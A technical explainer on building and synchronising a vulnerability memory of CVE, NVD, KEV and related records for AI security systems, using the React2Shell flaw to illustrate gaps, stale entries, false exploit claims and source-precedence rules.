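# Vulnerability memory for AI security systems: ingesting CVE records, and the risks of stale and poisoned knowledge

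## What a vulnerability memory is and how a CVE record reaches it

A vulnerability memory is a regularly updated store of published vulnerability data that an AI system reads when it answers a security question or takes a security action. Most of the data comes, directly or through intermediaries, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each disclosed flaw in software or hardware a unique identifier. A CVE record is the entry that describes the flaw. The list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries and now has more than 300,000. *CVE* (Rijo, 2026) explains that before the list existed, each vendor and database used its own label, so the same flaw could have a dozen names.

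The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the CVE list under contract to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). When the contract nearly lapsed in April 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on a letter in which MITRE warned that a break in service would damage national vulnerability databases, security tools and incident response.

A language model learns some of this material in training, but its training data stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the list keeps growing after that. Rijo cites a count of 81,927 records published in 2026 by 20 October, an average of 281 a day, compared with 131 a day in 2025. At that pace, a model six months past its cutoff lacks roughly 50,000 records. It also lacks every correction made since the cutoff to the records it was trained on.

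CVE-2025-55182, better known as React2Shell, illustrates both problems. React is a JavaScript library for building user interfaces, and its Server Components feature runs part of an application on the server. The server decodes requests from browsers, and until December 2025 a flaw in the decoding let anyone on the internet run code of their choosing on the server by sending it a request, without logging in. A model whose training data ended in November 2025 has no information about this flaw. A model trained on text from the first week of December may do worse, because that text contains a second identifier for the flaw that its issuer withdrew within hours, supposed exploit code that did not exploit the flaw, and a patching deadline that CISA later brought forward by two weeks.

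### From a bug report to the public databases

Security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November 2025 through the bug bounty programme of Meta, the company behind React. According to the advisory from React (2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed it the next day and a fix existed by 1 December. The React team then worked with hosting providers and open-source projects to validate the fix, and released it with the CVE identifier on 3 December.

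Meta could issue the identifier itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation entitled to assign CVE identifiers and publish the records. There were more than 530 CNAs in August 2026, most of them software vendors that number flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA should have "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. If it cannot decide whether one exists after an honest effort, it should still assign an identifier so that people can discuss the issue under one name. The rules include no outside test of the claim before publication. After publication, anyone may dispute a record, and a supervising body reviews CNAs that break the rules seriously or repeatedly.

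For React2Shell, the check was about as strong as possible because the people who confirmed the flaw owned the code. A CNA that publishes a record about another company's product may have much less evidence. It should make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier, but the record does not include a measure of how well anyone tested the claim.

Meta's record went onto the CVE list at 15:40 UTC on 3 December, according to the record's metadata in *CVE-2025-55182 (GCVE-0-2025-55182)* (2025), a copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. A CVE record is a structured file with one section for the CNA and others for Authorized Data Publishers (ADPs), organisations that may add data to another body's record. The React2Shell record has two ADP sections. The CVE Program used its section on 4 December to add links to a mailing list and a forum thread. CISA used the other to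 report that attackers were exploiting the flaw, that they could automate the attack, and that success gave them total control.

CISA calls this work Vulnrichment. It is one form of enrichment, which means adding severity scores, affected-product lists and weakness types to a bare CVE record. Beardsley explains in *Unlocking Vulnrichment* that CISA supplies a severity score or weakness type when the CNA left it out, and removes what it added if the CNA later provides better information. Meta had supplied both, so CISA did not add them. Readers who find a mistake in CISA's additions can report it on a public issue tracker.

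The record then goes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST. NVD usually republishes CVE records within an hour, and in this case it took 35 minutes. It has also taken in references, scores and weakness types from ADPs since November 2024, when NVD's *Final Group Post* (2024) announced the change. Its staff then enrich some of the records. NVD says a team member reads the references, searches the web for more, assigns a weakness type, adds a severity score if the record has none, and lists the affected products in a form that software can match. A second experienced team member checks the result. Both work only from public material, so they check the classification, and the procedure doesn't require them to reproduce the flaw.

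NIST first analysed the React2Shell record on 5 December, about 50 hours after publication, according to the change history in NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025). A genuine exploit had begun to circulate after around 30 hours, as Davidson (2025) noted in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*. A company that matched its software against the NVD's product list alone would have found nothing for most of a day after attackers had working code, even though the flaw was famous and had the maximum severity score. Since April 2026 the NVD has enriched only the records that meet its priority criteria, as NIST (2026) announced, so many others may never get a product list.

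### What the record contains

| Field | Content for CVE-2025-55182 | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-55182 | Meta |
| State | Published | Meta |
| Description | Remote code execution, without login, through unsafe decoding of requests to React Server Components | Meta |
| Affected versions | 19.0.0, 19.1.0 to 19.1.1, and 19.2.0 of three "react-server-dom" packages | Meta |
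| Severity (CVSS) | 10.0 | Meta |
| Weakness type (CWE) | CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data | Meta; NIST added the same type |
| Product names (CPE) | Four versions of React; many versions of Next.js | NIST, in the NVD copy |
| Exploitation | Active; in the KEV catalog since 5 December 2025 | CISA |
| References | Advisories from Meta and React; later a mailing list, a forum thread and a report of attacks | Meta, the CVE Program, CISA |
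| Dates | Reserved 8 August, assigned 2 December, published 3 December 2025; updated 26 February 2026 | Meta and the CVE list |

CVSS, the standard severity score, runs from 0 to 10. In the version Meta used, the score is calculated from eight answers about the vulnerability, including how much harm an attack would do. React2Shell has the worst possible answer to all eight. For example, an attacker can reach it over a network and needs no account or help from a user. The score measures how bad an attack would be, but not whether anyone is attacking. CISA's KEV catalog covers that by listing vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CWE is a shared catalog of weakness types, and CPE is the standard naming scheme that links a record to products and versions.

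The two lists of affected products differ. Meta's part of the record names three packages but not Next.js, a popular framework built on React, so a tool that matches on Meta's list can miss a Next.js site. The NVD's list includes Next.js, with ranges such as 15.0.0 up to but excluding 15.0.5, but it names React as a whole instead of the three packages. According to React, an application whose React code does not use a server is not affected, so a tool that matches on the NVD's list can raise a false alarm over an application that runs entirely in the browser. Neither list is exactly wrong, but an AI system that receives only one of them will give some users the wrong answer.

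A smaller risk is mistaking the date an identifier was reserved for the date the flaw was discovered. Meta reserved this identifier on 8 August, almost four months before Davidson reported the flaw. CNAs can reserve identifiers before they need them, and Meta evidently did so here. A model that confused the two dates would infer that Meta had known about a critical flaw since the summer without disclosing it.

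A CVE record has one of three states. "Reserved" means a CNA holds the number but has published no details, and the NVD leaves such records out. "Published" is the normal state. "Rejected" means nobody should use the number any more, usually because it duplicates another or because there was no vulnerability. CNAs rejected 1,787 records in 2025, or 3.58%, by a count that Rijo cites. "Disputed" is a tag rather than a state, and it marks a published record whose validity the vendor or another authority contests. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, from the CVE Program's podcast We Speak CVE. The programme requires its members to show the tag and its explanation wherever they display the record. That rule doesn't cover a company's import script, which loses the information about the dispute if it keeps only the description and the score.

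GitHub, also a CNA, reserved a second identifier, CVE-2025-66478, for the effect of React2Shell on Next.js, then rejected it on the evening of 3 December. The copy of the record held by GCVE (2025) marks it as a duplicate and has a field that lists CVE-2025-55182 as the replacement. The rules allow only one identifier where products share the vulnerable code, and Davidson accepted the rejection as technically correct. He also explained that the second identifier had seemed worth having because Next.js carries a copy of React inside its own package instead of listing it as a dependency, so many tools that scan dependencies do not recognise a Next.js site as vulnerable.

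The rejected number remained in use. Next.js' *CVE-2025-66478* uses it for the framework's own advisory, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66478* (2025), updated a day after the rejection, describes it as an ordinary live vulnerability. Both pages describe the flaw correctly and also give the React identifier. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* says that rejected records should generally be ignored. A developer who therefore deletes them from a vulnerability memory also loses the pointer to the replacement identifier. An analyst who reads about CVE-2025-66478 in the Next.js advisory and then queries the memory may be told that no such vulnerability exists.

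### From the company's store into the model's input

To build its own vulnerability memory, a company runs a job that downloads records from the CVE list, the NVD or another source and saves them. From this point on, nobody checks anything unless the company builds the check. When a question comes in, the system searches the saved records and adds the ones it finds to the model's input before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, so the system has to add a record to the input again each time the model needs it.

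Searching is easy when the question contains a CVE identifier. For a question such as "is there a known problem with how React decodes requests?", many systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for the question and looks for the records whose embeddings are closest to it. The closest records are not necessarily relevant, and GCVE warns that its list of nearest vulnerabilities, which is computed this way, has "no measured accuracy".

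The simplest use of a vulnerability memory is to answer an analyst's question, such as whether a company's web shop is open to React2Shell. The model compares the vulnerable versions in the record with the installed versions in the company's software inventory. Meta's part of the record does not list the fixed versions as such, so the model needs React's advisory, one of the references, to recommend 19.0.1, 19.1.2 or 19.2.1. The comparison may still not settle whether an attack would succeed. Davidson pointed out that some hosting providers had added protections inside the running application, so scanners flagged sites that were, as far as he knew, protected. He advised patching anyway when in doubt.

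Another use is ranking vulnerabilities, since no security team can treat 281 new records a day as equally urgent. CISA's three judgements, on exploitation, automation and impact, are meant to help with this. The KEV catalog is a much shorter list, with 1,754 entries in October 2026, and a US directive of June 2026 makes inclusion in it one factor in how federal civilian agencies rank their patches. A model can combine these fields with information about the company's own systems, such as which servers face the internet, but the ranking will be only as reliable as the fields.

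The third use is to act without waiting for a person, which requires an agent. A plain model takes one input and returns one output. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent observes the current state, picks an action such as running a scanner or querying a database, carries it out, and reasons over the result before the next step. A security agent might open a ticket for the owner of each affected service or, with more autonomy, write the patch.

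Vercel, the hosting company that maintains Next.js, began automated upgrades within days of React2Shell, on 8 December according to its *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025). According to Vercel's *Automated React2Shell vulnerability patching is now available*, its agent finds vulnerable packages in a customer's project, tests the upgrade in an isolated environment and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's owner can accept or decline. One of these pull requests, *Fix React Server Components CVE vulnerabilities*, takes its version numbers from React's advisory and is a draft left for someone to merge. A person makes the final decision only because Vercel designed the service that way. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that researchers can build agents that act, but have yet to set firm limits on what those agents may do or make their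 actions auditable.

### Weights, store and notes

An AI system's information about a vulnerability can come from any of three places, and its user usually cannot tell which. One is the model's weights. Knowledge in the weights stops at the training cutoff and has no provenance, meaning no record of who stated it, where and when. An operator cannot easily find one record in the weights, let alone correct it.

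The vulnerability memory proper is the external store, where each record has an identifier, a source and dates. An operator can replace a record when its source changes.

Agents also keep notes. Nie and colleagues describe long-term memory in which an agent saves earlier findings or a map of the systems it has discovered, so that it need not repeat the work. Such notes often contain conclusions drawn from records, and updating the record does not update the conclusion. CISA added React2Shell to the KEV catalog on 5 December with a deadline of 26 December for federal agencies, then on 9 December moved the deadline to 12 December. An agent that read the record on 6 December might have saved the note "patch by 26 December". Synchronising after the change would correct the store but not the note. If the agent consulted its notes first, it would plan to finish two weeks late.

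### Missing, stale and false knowledge

A model's training data lacks vulnerabilities disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, but a store has gaps too. An advisory can mention an identifier before the record exists, which NVD's *CVE FAQs* call "Reserved but Public". The rules give a CNA up to 72 hours to publish the record after it discloses an identifier it has assigned. A record can also exist without product names, as in the first two days of React2Shell. If a search returns nothing, a model may report that a product has no known vulnerabilities when the store has nothing on it yet.

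A stale record is a stored record, or a conclusion drawn from one, that was correct when saved but is now out of date. CIRCL's copy of the React2Shell record contains an example. The file combines data from several sources, some of it from June 2026. CISA's catalog entry gives the corrected deadline of 12 December, but the NVD's version, last modified on 6 December 2025, still gives 26 December. A model that received the whole file would have to work out from the timestamps which date to trust.

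False knowledge was wrong from the start. Less than twelve hours after the React2Shell record appeared, Davidson warned that many of the "proofs of concept" in circulation were not genuine. They worked only if a developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to the public, which the real flaw does not require. Publications had repeated them, as had some vulnerability aggregators, which a company might use to fill its store. Davidson worried that people would test their servers with a bogus exploit, see it fail and conclude that they were safe. In this case the false information came from material around the CVE record, which was itself sound. A record is false when its central claim is untrue, whatever its author's motive, as with the fabricated records about the SQLite database.

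Adding sources fills gaps, and synchronising more often keeps records from going stale, but both can also bring in false claims faster because neither checks whether a claim is true. A company that had added more aggregators to its feed on 4 December and polled them every few minutes would probably have received the bogus exploits sooner.

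## Choosing the data sources

A vulnerability memory can draw on about nine kinds of feed, which are less independent than they look. The NVD, CISA's additions, the European database and the exploit-likelihood scores all attach their data to CVE identifiers, so a mistake in a CVE record tends to turn up in several of them, and five matching copies of a claim may all come from one person at one CNA. GitHub's advisories, the open-source database OSV and vendors' own advisories can exist without a CVE record, which makes them the most useful sources to add.

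| Feed | What it covers | Who vouches for it | How quickly it moves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Disclosed flaws in any software or hardware | The CNA that issued the identifier | Usually on the day of disclosure or within 72 hours | Malicious packages, misconfigured systems, flaws without an identifier |
| NVD | All published CVE records, with product names for some | NIST staff, for the fields they add | Copies records within about an hour; enrichment takes a day, longer, or never comes | Product names for most low-priority records |
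| CISA's added data (Vulnrichment) | Judgements on exploitation, automation and impact; missing scores and weakness types | CISA | After publication, so the newest records may lack it | Product lists |
| KEV catalog | Vulnerabilities that attackers have used | CISA | About 19 additions a month over three years | Attacks that CISA has not confirmed |
| GitHub advisories | Open-source packages | GitHub's reviewers or the project's maintainers | Sometimes ahead of the CVE record | Most commercial software and hardware |
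| OSV | Open-source packages from many databases, including malicious packages | The database each entry came from | Follows those databases | Most commercial software |
| Vendor advisories | One vendor's products, with the fixed versions | The vendor | Usually together with the fix | Other companies' products |
| European Union Vulnerability Database | Mostly the same flaws as the CVE list, under CVE identifiers | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Depends on the CVE list | Most flaws without a CVE identifier |
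| EPSS | The probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days | Nobody individually; a statistical model computes it | Daily | The reason for a score; anything without a CVE identifier |

Malicious packages are a large omission from CVE records. Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026*, a security vendor's report, puts their number in 2025 at 192,742, four times the number of CVE records. Someone wrote these packages to do harm, so there is no flaw to fix and they get no CVE identifier. The ratio is a little misleading, because 142,256 of the packages appeared in November, during a worm outbreak. But the other eleven months still averaged about 4,600 packages, slightly more than the monthly average for CVE records. A memory built only on CVE records will not warn a developer who asks about one of these packages.

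Many of GitHub's advisories also lacked CVE identifiers until recently. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 4,313 CVE records from GitHub in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier, and attributed the rise to a larger team and a campaign to assign CVE identifiers to old advisories. A company that was already importing GitHub's feed had much of this information before the CVE records appeared. It now has some of it twice, unless its import script links GitHub's identifiers to the new CVE identifiers.

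Lists of exploited vulnerabilities differ in what they count. Google's threat intelligence group found 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026 (Greig, 2026). For the same eight months, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 674 new listings across the catalogs of CISA, the EU, CIRCL and the security company VulnCheck. A catalog can list a flaw years after its disclosure, which accounts for some of the difference. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog grows slowly by comparison, with 680 additions in three years according to SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026). A flaw's absence from the KEV catalog is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

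CISA's directive of June 2026 combines several of these feeds. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), federal agencies ask whether the affected system faces the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies can answer the first question from their own inventory, the second from the KEV catalog, and the last two from CISA's added data. None of this requires a CVSS score, so a company that wants its AI system to rank patches this way can do so without the NVD, though it still needs a way to match records to its products.

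### Far more records than forecast

In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast a median of 59,427 new CVE records for the year. Its 90% interval was 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 109,348 by 5 December, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. CNAs published 17,223 records in November, or 574 a day. At that rate, the count will pass the top of FIRST's interval around 20 December. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* gives FIRST's median for 2027 as 51,018, less than half the 2026 total so far.

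Almost all of the overshoot came after April. CNAs had published about 20,300 records by the end of that month, close to a third of FIRST's median forecast for the year (a third is 19,809). Gamblin reported in May that the count was running 46% above FIRST's forecast, but he compared it with a figure of 43,757 for the year, well below the median that FIRST published. He projected 65,632 for the full year, and the count passed that in September.

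He also argued that the early growth came mostly from cataloguing, as GitHub and VulnCheck numbered flaws that had previously gone unnumbered. That explanation fits the autumn less well. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the current volume to people searching code with AI. However, VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's records, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, whose model Claude Mythos Preview drew most of the attention.

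A severity filter no longer makes this volume manageable. Of November's records, 7,995 had a CVSS score of 7 or more, which is 267 a day. Filtering by evidence of exploitation leaves far fewer records. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed stable as the total has grown. Gamblin called a record "actionable" if it was in the KEV catalog or had an EPSS score above 10%, and forecast that under 1% of the new records from GitHub and VulnCheck would qualify. His threshold is arbitrary, and EPSS can rise after a record appears, so a company should rank records by these signals but keep all of them in its store.

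### What the NVD stopped doing in April 2026

A backlog of unenriched records began to build up at NIST in February 2024, and the agency expected to clear it by the end of that fiscal year. In November 2024 it called that estimate optimistic, according to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*, because data from ADPs arrived in a format that its systems could not import efficiently. On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were up by nearly another third in the first quarter of 2026. NIST had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up with submissions.

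NIST now gives priority to records that meet at least one of these criteria, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* sets out:

- The vulnerability is in the KEV catalog. NVD aims to enrich these within one business day of their addition.
- It affects software that the US federal government uses.
- It affects "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. This includes operating systems, web browsers, identity management, endpoint security, remote access and backup software. Libraries count only in specific cases, when critical software needs them to work.

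All other records still enter the NVD, with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a record, but NIST promises only to schedule requests as resources allow. It also acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities.

The change also affects severity scores. NIST used to score every record itself, even when the CNA had already done so, which gave users a second opinion. It no longer does this routinely, but its staff may still add a score if they notice that the CNA's is inconsistent with the public evidence, or if a user asks for one.

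NIST also used to re-analyse every enriched record that later changed, but now it does so only if it knows of a change that materially affects the data it added. Suppose a vendor discovers that two more versions are vulnerable and corrects its CVE record. If nobody at NIST notices, the NVD will contain the vendor's new version list beside NIST's old product list. The label "Modified After Enrichment" marks records that have changed since NIST analysed them. An import script should save this label, because it is the only warning that the product list may be out of date.

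NIST moved all backlogged CVEs with an NVD publication date before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category. None were KEV entries, because NIST had always enriched those first. NIST may enrich the backlogged records later, but a builder should assume that many records from 2024 to early 2026 will never get a product list from the NVD.

NIST enriched an average of about 3,500 records a month in 2025. If that rate has held, it now enriches roughly one new record in five. Poleg observes in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* that the NVD rates a roughly constant number of records each month, so a chart of its scores hides the rise in publications. Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* describes the "vast majority" of records as lacking usable metadata from NIST. Tenable sells vulnerability management software, but this description seems about right. The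 CNA and CISA may still have supplied some metadata for those records.

### What an empty field does to a filter

Suppose a flaw in a small open-source library falls outside NIST's criteria, and its CVE record in the company's store has a clear description but no CPE names. When an analyst asks the AI system whether the library has known vulnerabilities, the system first filters for records whose CPE names match the library, which excludes this one. The model receives no records and answers that there are no known vulnerabilities. An embedding search over the descriptions might have found the record if the filter had not removed it first.

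Missing scores cause a similar error. In SQL, an empty field does not satisfy the condition "score of at least 7", so the query leaves the record out without an error message. Some import scripts replace an empty score with 0, which is worse because 0 means no severity on the CVSS scale, and the model then cannot tell an unscored flaw from a harmless one.

According to Epoch AI's figures, 9% of new records on the CVE list in November 2026 had no score from either the CNA or an ADP. In the first days of December the share was 19%, probably because CISA had not reached the newest records yet. The share is higher for old records, at 54% of those published in July 2022, because many CNAs left scoring to the NVD at the time. A builder therefore still needs the NVD for older scores, even if its coverage of new records is poor.

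Even when NIST enriches a record, the product list can arrive too late, as it did for React2Shell. Cornelißen reports that CrowdStrike found 88% of attacks with a public proof of concept began within 48 hours of the proof's release.

The remedy is to treat "unknown" as a separate value, as Epoch AI does in its dataset by giving unscored records their own category. In a vulnerability memory, a filter should let records with unknown values through and flag the empty field to the model. For products, the system can fall back on the CNA's list of affected software and on the package names in GitHub's advisories or OSV. Matching on these is less consistent, because CNAs may write the same vendor's name differently, and it will raise some false alarms. A builder can measure the effect of missing data by counting how many records each filter removes only because a field is empty.

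### Whether the sources will last

MITRE's warning of April 2025 came one day before its contract ran out. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*, CISA used an option on the last evening to extend the $57.8 million contract to 16 March 2026. MITRE said that if the contract had lapsed, it would have added no new records and the CVE website would eventually have closed, though the old records would have remained on GitHub. The NVD, the KEV catalog, EPSS and the European database would have had no new CVE identifiers to attach their data to.

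The extension's end date passed without a visible interruption. CNAs published 5,923 records in March 2026 and 5,649 in April, and MITRE still runs the list for CISA. But the programme still depends on the US government, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* describes as its only funder since it began. The paper calls on other countries to contribute money and staff. In April 2025 several members of the programme's board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take it over. CISA rejected that idea in September 2025, arguing that private owners would have conflicts of interest. ENISA is seeking to become a top-level supervisor of CNAs within the programme while it builds its own services.

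The US Congress may settle part of this. In June, DiMolfetta reported on a proposal to write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law through the 2027 defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). By August, officials were warning Congress that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

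Smaller sources can disappear with much less notice. CISA ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September 2026, eleven days after *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the decision. A script that read the bulletin would have stopped finding new entries. A company can limit the damage from such losses by keeping a full local copy of the CVE list, giving each vulnerability its own internal identifier, and using at least one feed, such as OSV, that can publish without a CVE number. It should also set an alarm for any feed that stops updating.

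CISA wants the CVE Program to move from growth to quality. Its framework, *Establishing a Quality Era Framework*, published on 22 September 2026, covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) lists possible measures, including the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often records need correction after publication. Both would be useful for deciding how far to trust the list. However, CISA set no targets or deadlines, and *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that experts were sceptical because CISA had not released baseline figures or dealt with software identifiers. For a vulnerability memory, the omission of software identifiers matters more than the missing baseline figures, because the NVD's retreat does the most harm to matching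 records to products.

NIST issued a request for information on modernizing the NVD on 12 August 2026, with 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). It asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient for an AI-driven environment (ANSI, 2026, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*). It also asked which tasks AI could take over, which should stay under human review, and how to connect the NVD to vendor advisories (TechInformed, *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*).

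One reply, from the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, was *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek. It treats the NVD's trouble as part of a wider problem and proposes four structural changes to rebuild the CVE ecosystem. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault he was mainly worried about AI that fixes vulnerabilities. He would accept it in test environments but not yet in production systems.

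Without waiting for the replies, NIST announced in its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) a session on 17 September about an AI agent workflow that helps enrich NVD records, with early results. If the workflow succeeds, many more records will have product names. A company's model may also soon be reading fields that another model generated, so a builder should record which fields those are if NIST marks them.

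### Which source wins when two disagree

Disagreements will become more common, because CISA plans to let more organisations add data to CVE records as ADPs. It is better to rank sources separately for each field than to use a single ranking, because a source can be authoritative about one field and merely copy another. Each field's ranking would start with whoever is in the best position to know the answer. *CVE DQAF*, a draft data quality framework from a CVE Program working group, makes the related point that fields can fail in different ways. A weakness type, for example, can be absent, too vague to be useful, or wrong.

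| Field | First choice | If that is empty | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and "disputed" tag | CVE list | No fallback | None; keep the explanation with the tag |
| Affected and fixed versions | Advisory from the supplier of the product | CNA's list, then GitHub or OSV, then the NVD | If another source lists more versions, report the conflict |
| Product names for matching | NVD's CPE names | Package names from GitHub or OSV, then the CNA's product list | Distrust CPE names marked "Modified After Enrichment" |
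| Severity | CNA's CVSS score | CISA's score, then the NVD's | If the NVD has added a different score, show both |
| Weakness type | CNA | CISA, then the NVD | Prefer a more specific type if the two are compatible |
| Known exploitation | Any trusted catalog that lists the flaw | Treat as unknown | A US federal deadline comes only from CISA |
| Likelihood of exploitation | Today's EPSS score | Treat as unknown | Confirmed exploitation overrides it |

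The order of sources for severity scores follows Epoch AI's, which takes the CNA's score first and fills gaps from ADPs. When a record has scores in several versions of CVSS, Epoch AI uses version 4.0, then 3.1, then 3.0. The NVD comes last here because it no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has given one. A new NVD score that differs from the CNA's is therefore worth checking, since someone probably asked for it or saw a problem. The import script has to read the whole record. The CVE Program's official download, *CVE List V5*, has a notice that users may need to process two containers per record, and a script that reads only the CNA's container will miss the scores that CISA added.

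The order in which to trust sources is more debatable for affected versions. A supplier knows which release contains the fix, but it also benefits from a short list of affected products. When an analyst asks, the system can give each list with its source. An agent that acts alone needs a stricter rule. It is safer for the agent to treat a version as affected if any trusted source lists it, then check before changing anything, though some of this work will be unnecessary.

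The NVD assigns weakness types from only a subset of the CWE catalog, so its classification can be broader than the CNA's without being wrong. One credible report is enough to treat a vulnerability as exploited, because no catalog can show that a vulnerability has never been exploited.

When sources conflict, the store should keep the values it does not use, each with its source and retrieval date, so that the order of precedence among sources can change later without a new import. Choosing the value with the latest timestamp is unreliable, partly because some timestamps are wrong. A fixed order also will not catch a fabricated record, since there may be no other source that contradicts its CNA. Scoring sources by credibility is a separate defence.

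Under these rules, the severity score for React2Shell is Meta's 10.0. The fixed versions of React and Next.js come from each project's own advisory, which resolves the discrepancy between Meta's list and the NVD's. The federal deadline comes from CISA's catalog rather than the NVD's outdated copy.

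## Keeping the copy synchronised with its sources

Rules about which source to trust only help if the store's copy of that source is current. CISA moved the React2Shell deadline four days after setting it, so a store that had stopped importing the KEV catalog on 6 December 2025 would still give the old deadline, even if it applied the right rule. Keeping the copy current requires one full download, frequent small updates, and an occasional full comparison of the store with the source.

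### The procedure

1. Download everything once. The CVE Program offers the CVE list as a Git repository, a set of files with their full history of changes, and as a zip file made each midnight UTC. The repository suits a vulnerability memory better because its history shows when each record changed. For the NVD, the job requests records page by page from index 0 until it passes the total that the NVD gives. NVD's *API Workflows* recommends registering for a key, which raises the limit on requests, and pausing six seconds between them.
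2. Check the structure of each record before saving it. The CVE list contains records in several versions of the format, and each record names its own version, so the job should validate it against that one. It should set aside any record that fails, log the error and carry on with the rest.
3. Insert or update by identifier. If the store has no record with that identifier, the job creates one. Otherwise it saves the new version and marks the old one as superseded. Importing an unchanged record again then has no effect.
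4. Fetch changes at short intervals, with time windows that overlap. After a run that began at 14:00, the next run might request everything changed since 12:00.
5. Retry failed requests, waiting longer after each failure. The job should move its starting point forward only after it has saved every page.
6. Rebuild any embeddings, summaries or links that the system made from a changed record.
7. Compare the whole store with a fresh full download about once a week.

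The overlap is necessary because records do not always become visible in the order of their timestamps. NVD suggests starting each request at the time of the last record received, which leaves no margin. If a database stamps a record at 13:59 but does not show it to users until 14:01, a run at 14:00 misses it, and the period requested by the next run starts too late to include it.

Results can also shift while a job is reading them. Suppose the job has read the first 2,000 of 5,000 changed records when one of those 2,000 changes again and drops out of the time window. Every later record moves up one place, so the job skips the one that moved from place 2,001 to place 2,000. The job can usually detect this by comparing the total number of results at the start and end of the run, and can then repeat the run.

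At 2,000 records a page, downloading 300,000 records takes 150 requests, and the pauses between requests alone add up to 15 minutes. The full download can take much longer: Black Marble's *Lower API impact way of updating NVD Vulnerability Dependency data* describes downloads that took hours instead of minutes, with many timeouts, and attributes this to the number of updates to the NVD and tighter limits on requests. A company with several security tools should therefore download the NVD once and let all of them read the local copy.

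After an outage, the job can catch up only as far back as the source allows. NVD's file of recent changes covers the previous eight days, and NVD (2021) limited each date-range query to 120 days.

| Route | How often to expect changes | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list, Git repository | About every 7 minutes | The repository's whole history |
| CVE list, hourly zip file | Hourly | The most recent midnight UTC |
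| CVE list, log of changes | As the repository changes | Normally 30 days |
| NVD, query by modification date | NVD allows automated requests every two hours | 120 days per query |
| NVD, "modified" file | Every two hours | Eight days |

The hourly zip file contains all changes since midnight, so a job usually needs only the latest one, but a job that was down from 22:00 until 01:00 also needs the new midnight file. The log of changes is risky because it covers only a limited period. The vulnerability database for the Go programming language uses this log, and according to a comment in Go's code, the starting date must lie within the past month. In the second half of February 2026, the CVE Program cut the log to 15 days because it was rewriting dates in so many records that the file would have grown too large. A script that read the log once a month would have missed changes from the first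 half of the month since its last run.

The weekly comparison catches what the other steps miss. The company Verimu works this way with OSV, processing the list of changes every hour and refreshing from the full file every week. The job should import any record missing from the store and count it as a miss. The weekly number of misses shows how well the incremental updates are working. If a record exists only in the store, someone should investigate before the job deletes anything. The CVE list keeps its rejected records, so a record missing from the source is more likely to mean a damaged download than a real deletion.

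### Rejected records and derived data

When a CNA rejects an identifier, the job should keep the stored record and mark it as rejected. Deleting the record loses the pointer to any replacement, and a later import can recreate it. For example, GitLab's page still listed CVE-2025-66478, the rejected second identifier for React2Shell, as a live vulnerability. If the store had deleted that record, a job importing GitLab's data would find no match and create a new one that looked valid. A retained record would match the import and stay rejected, because only the CVE list decides a record's state.

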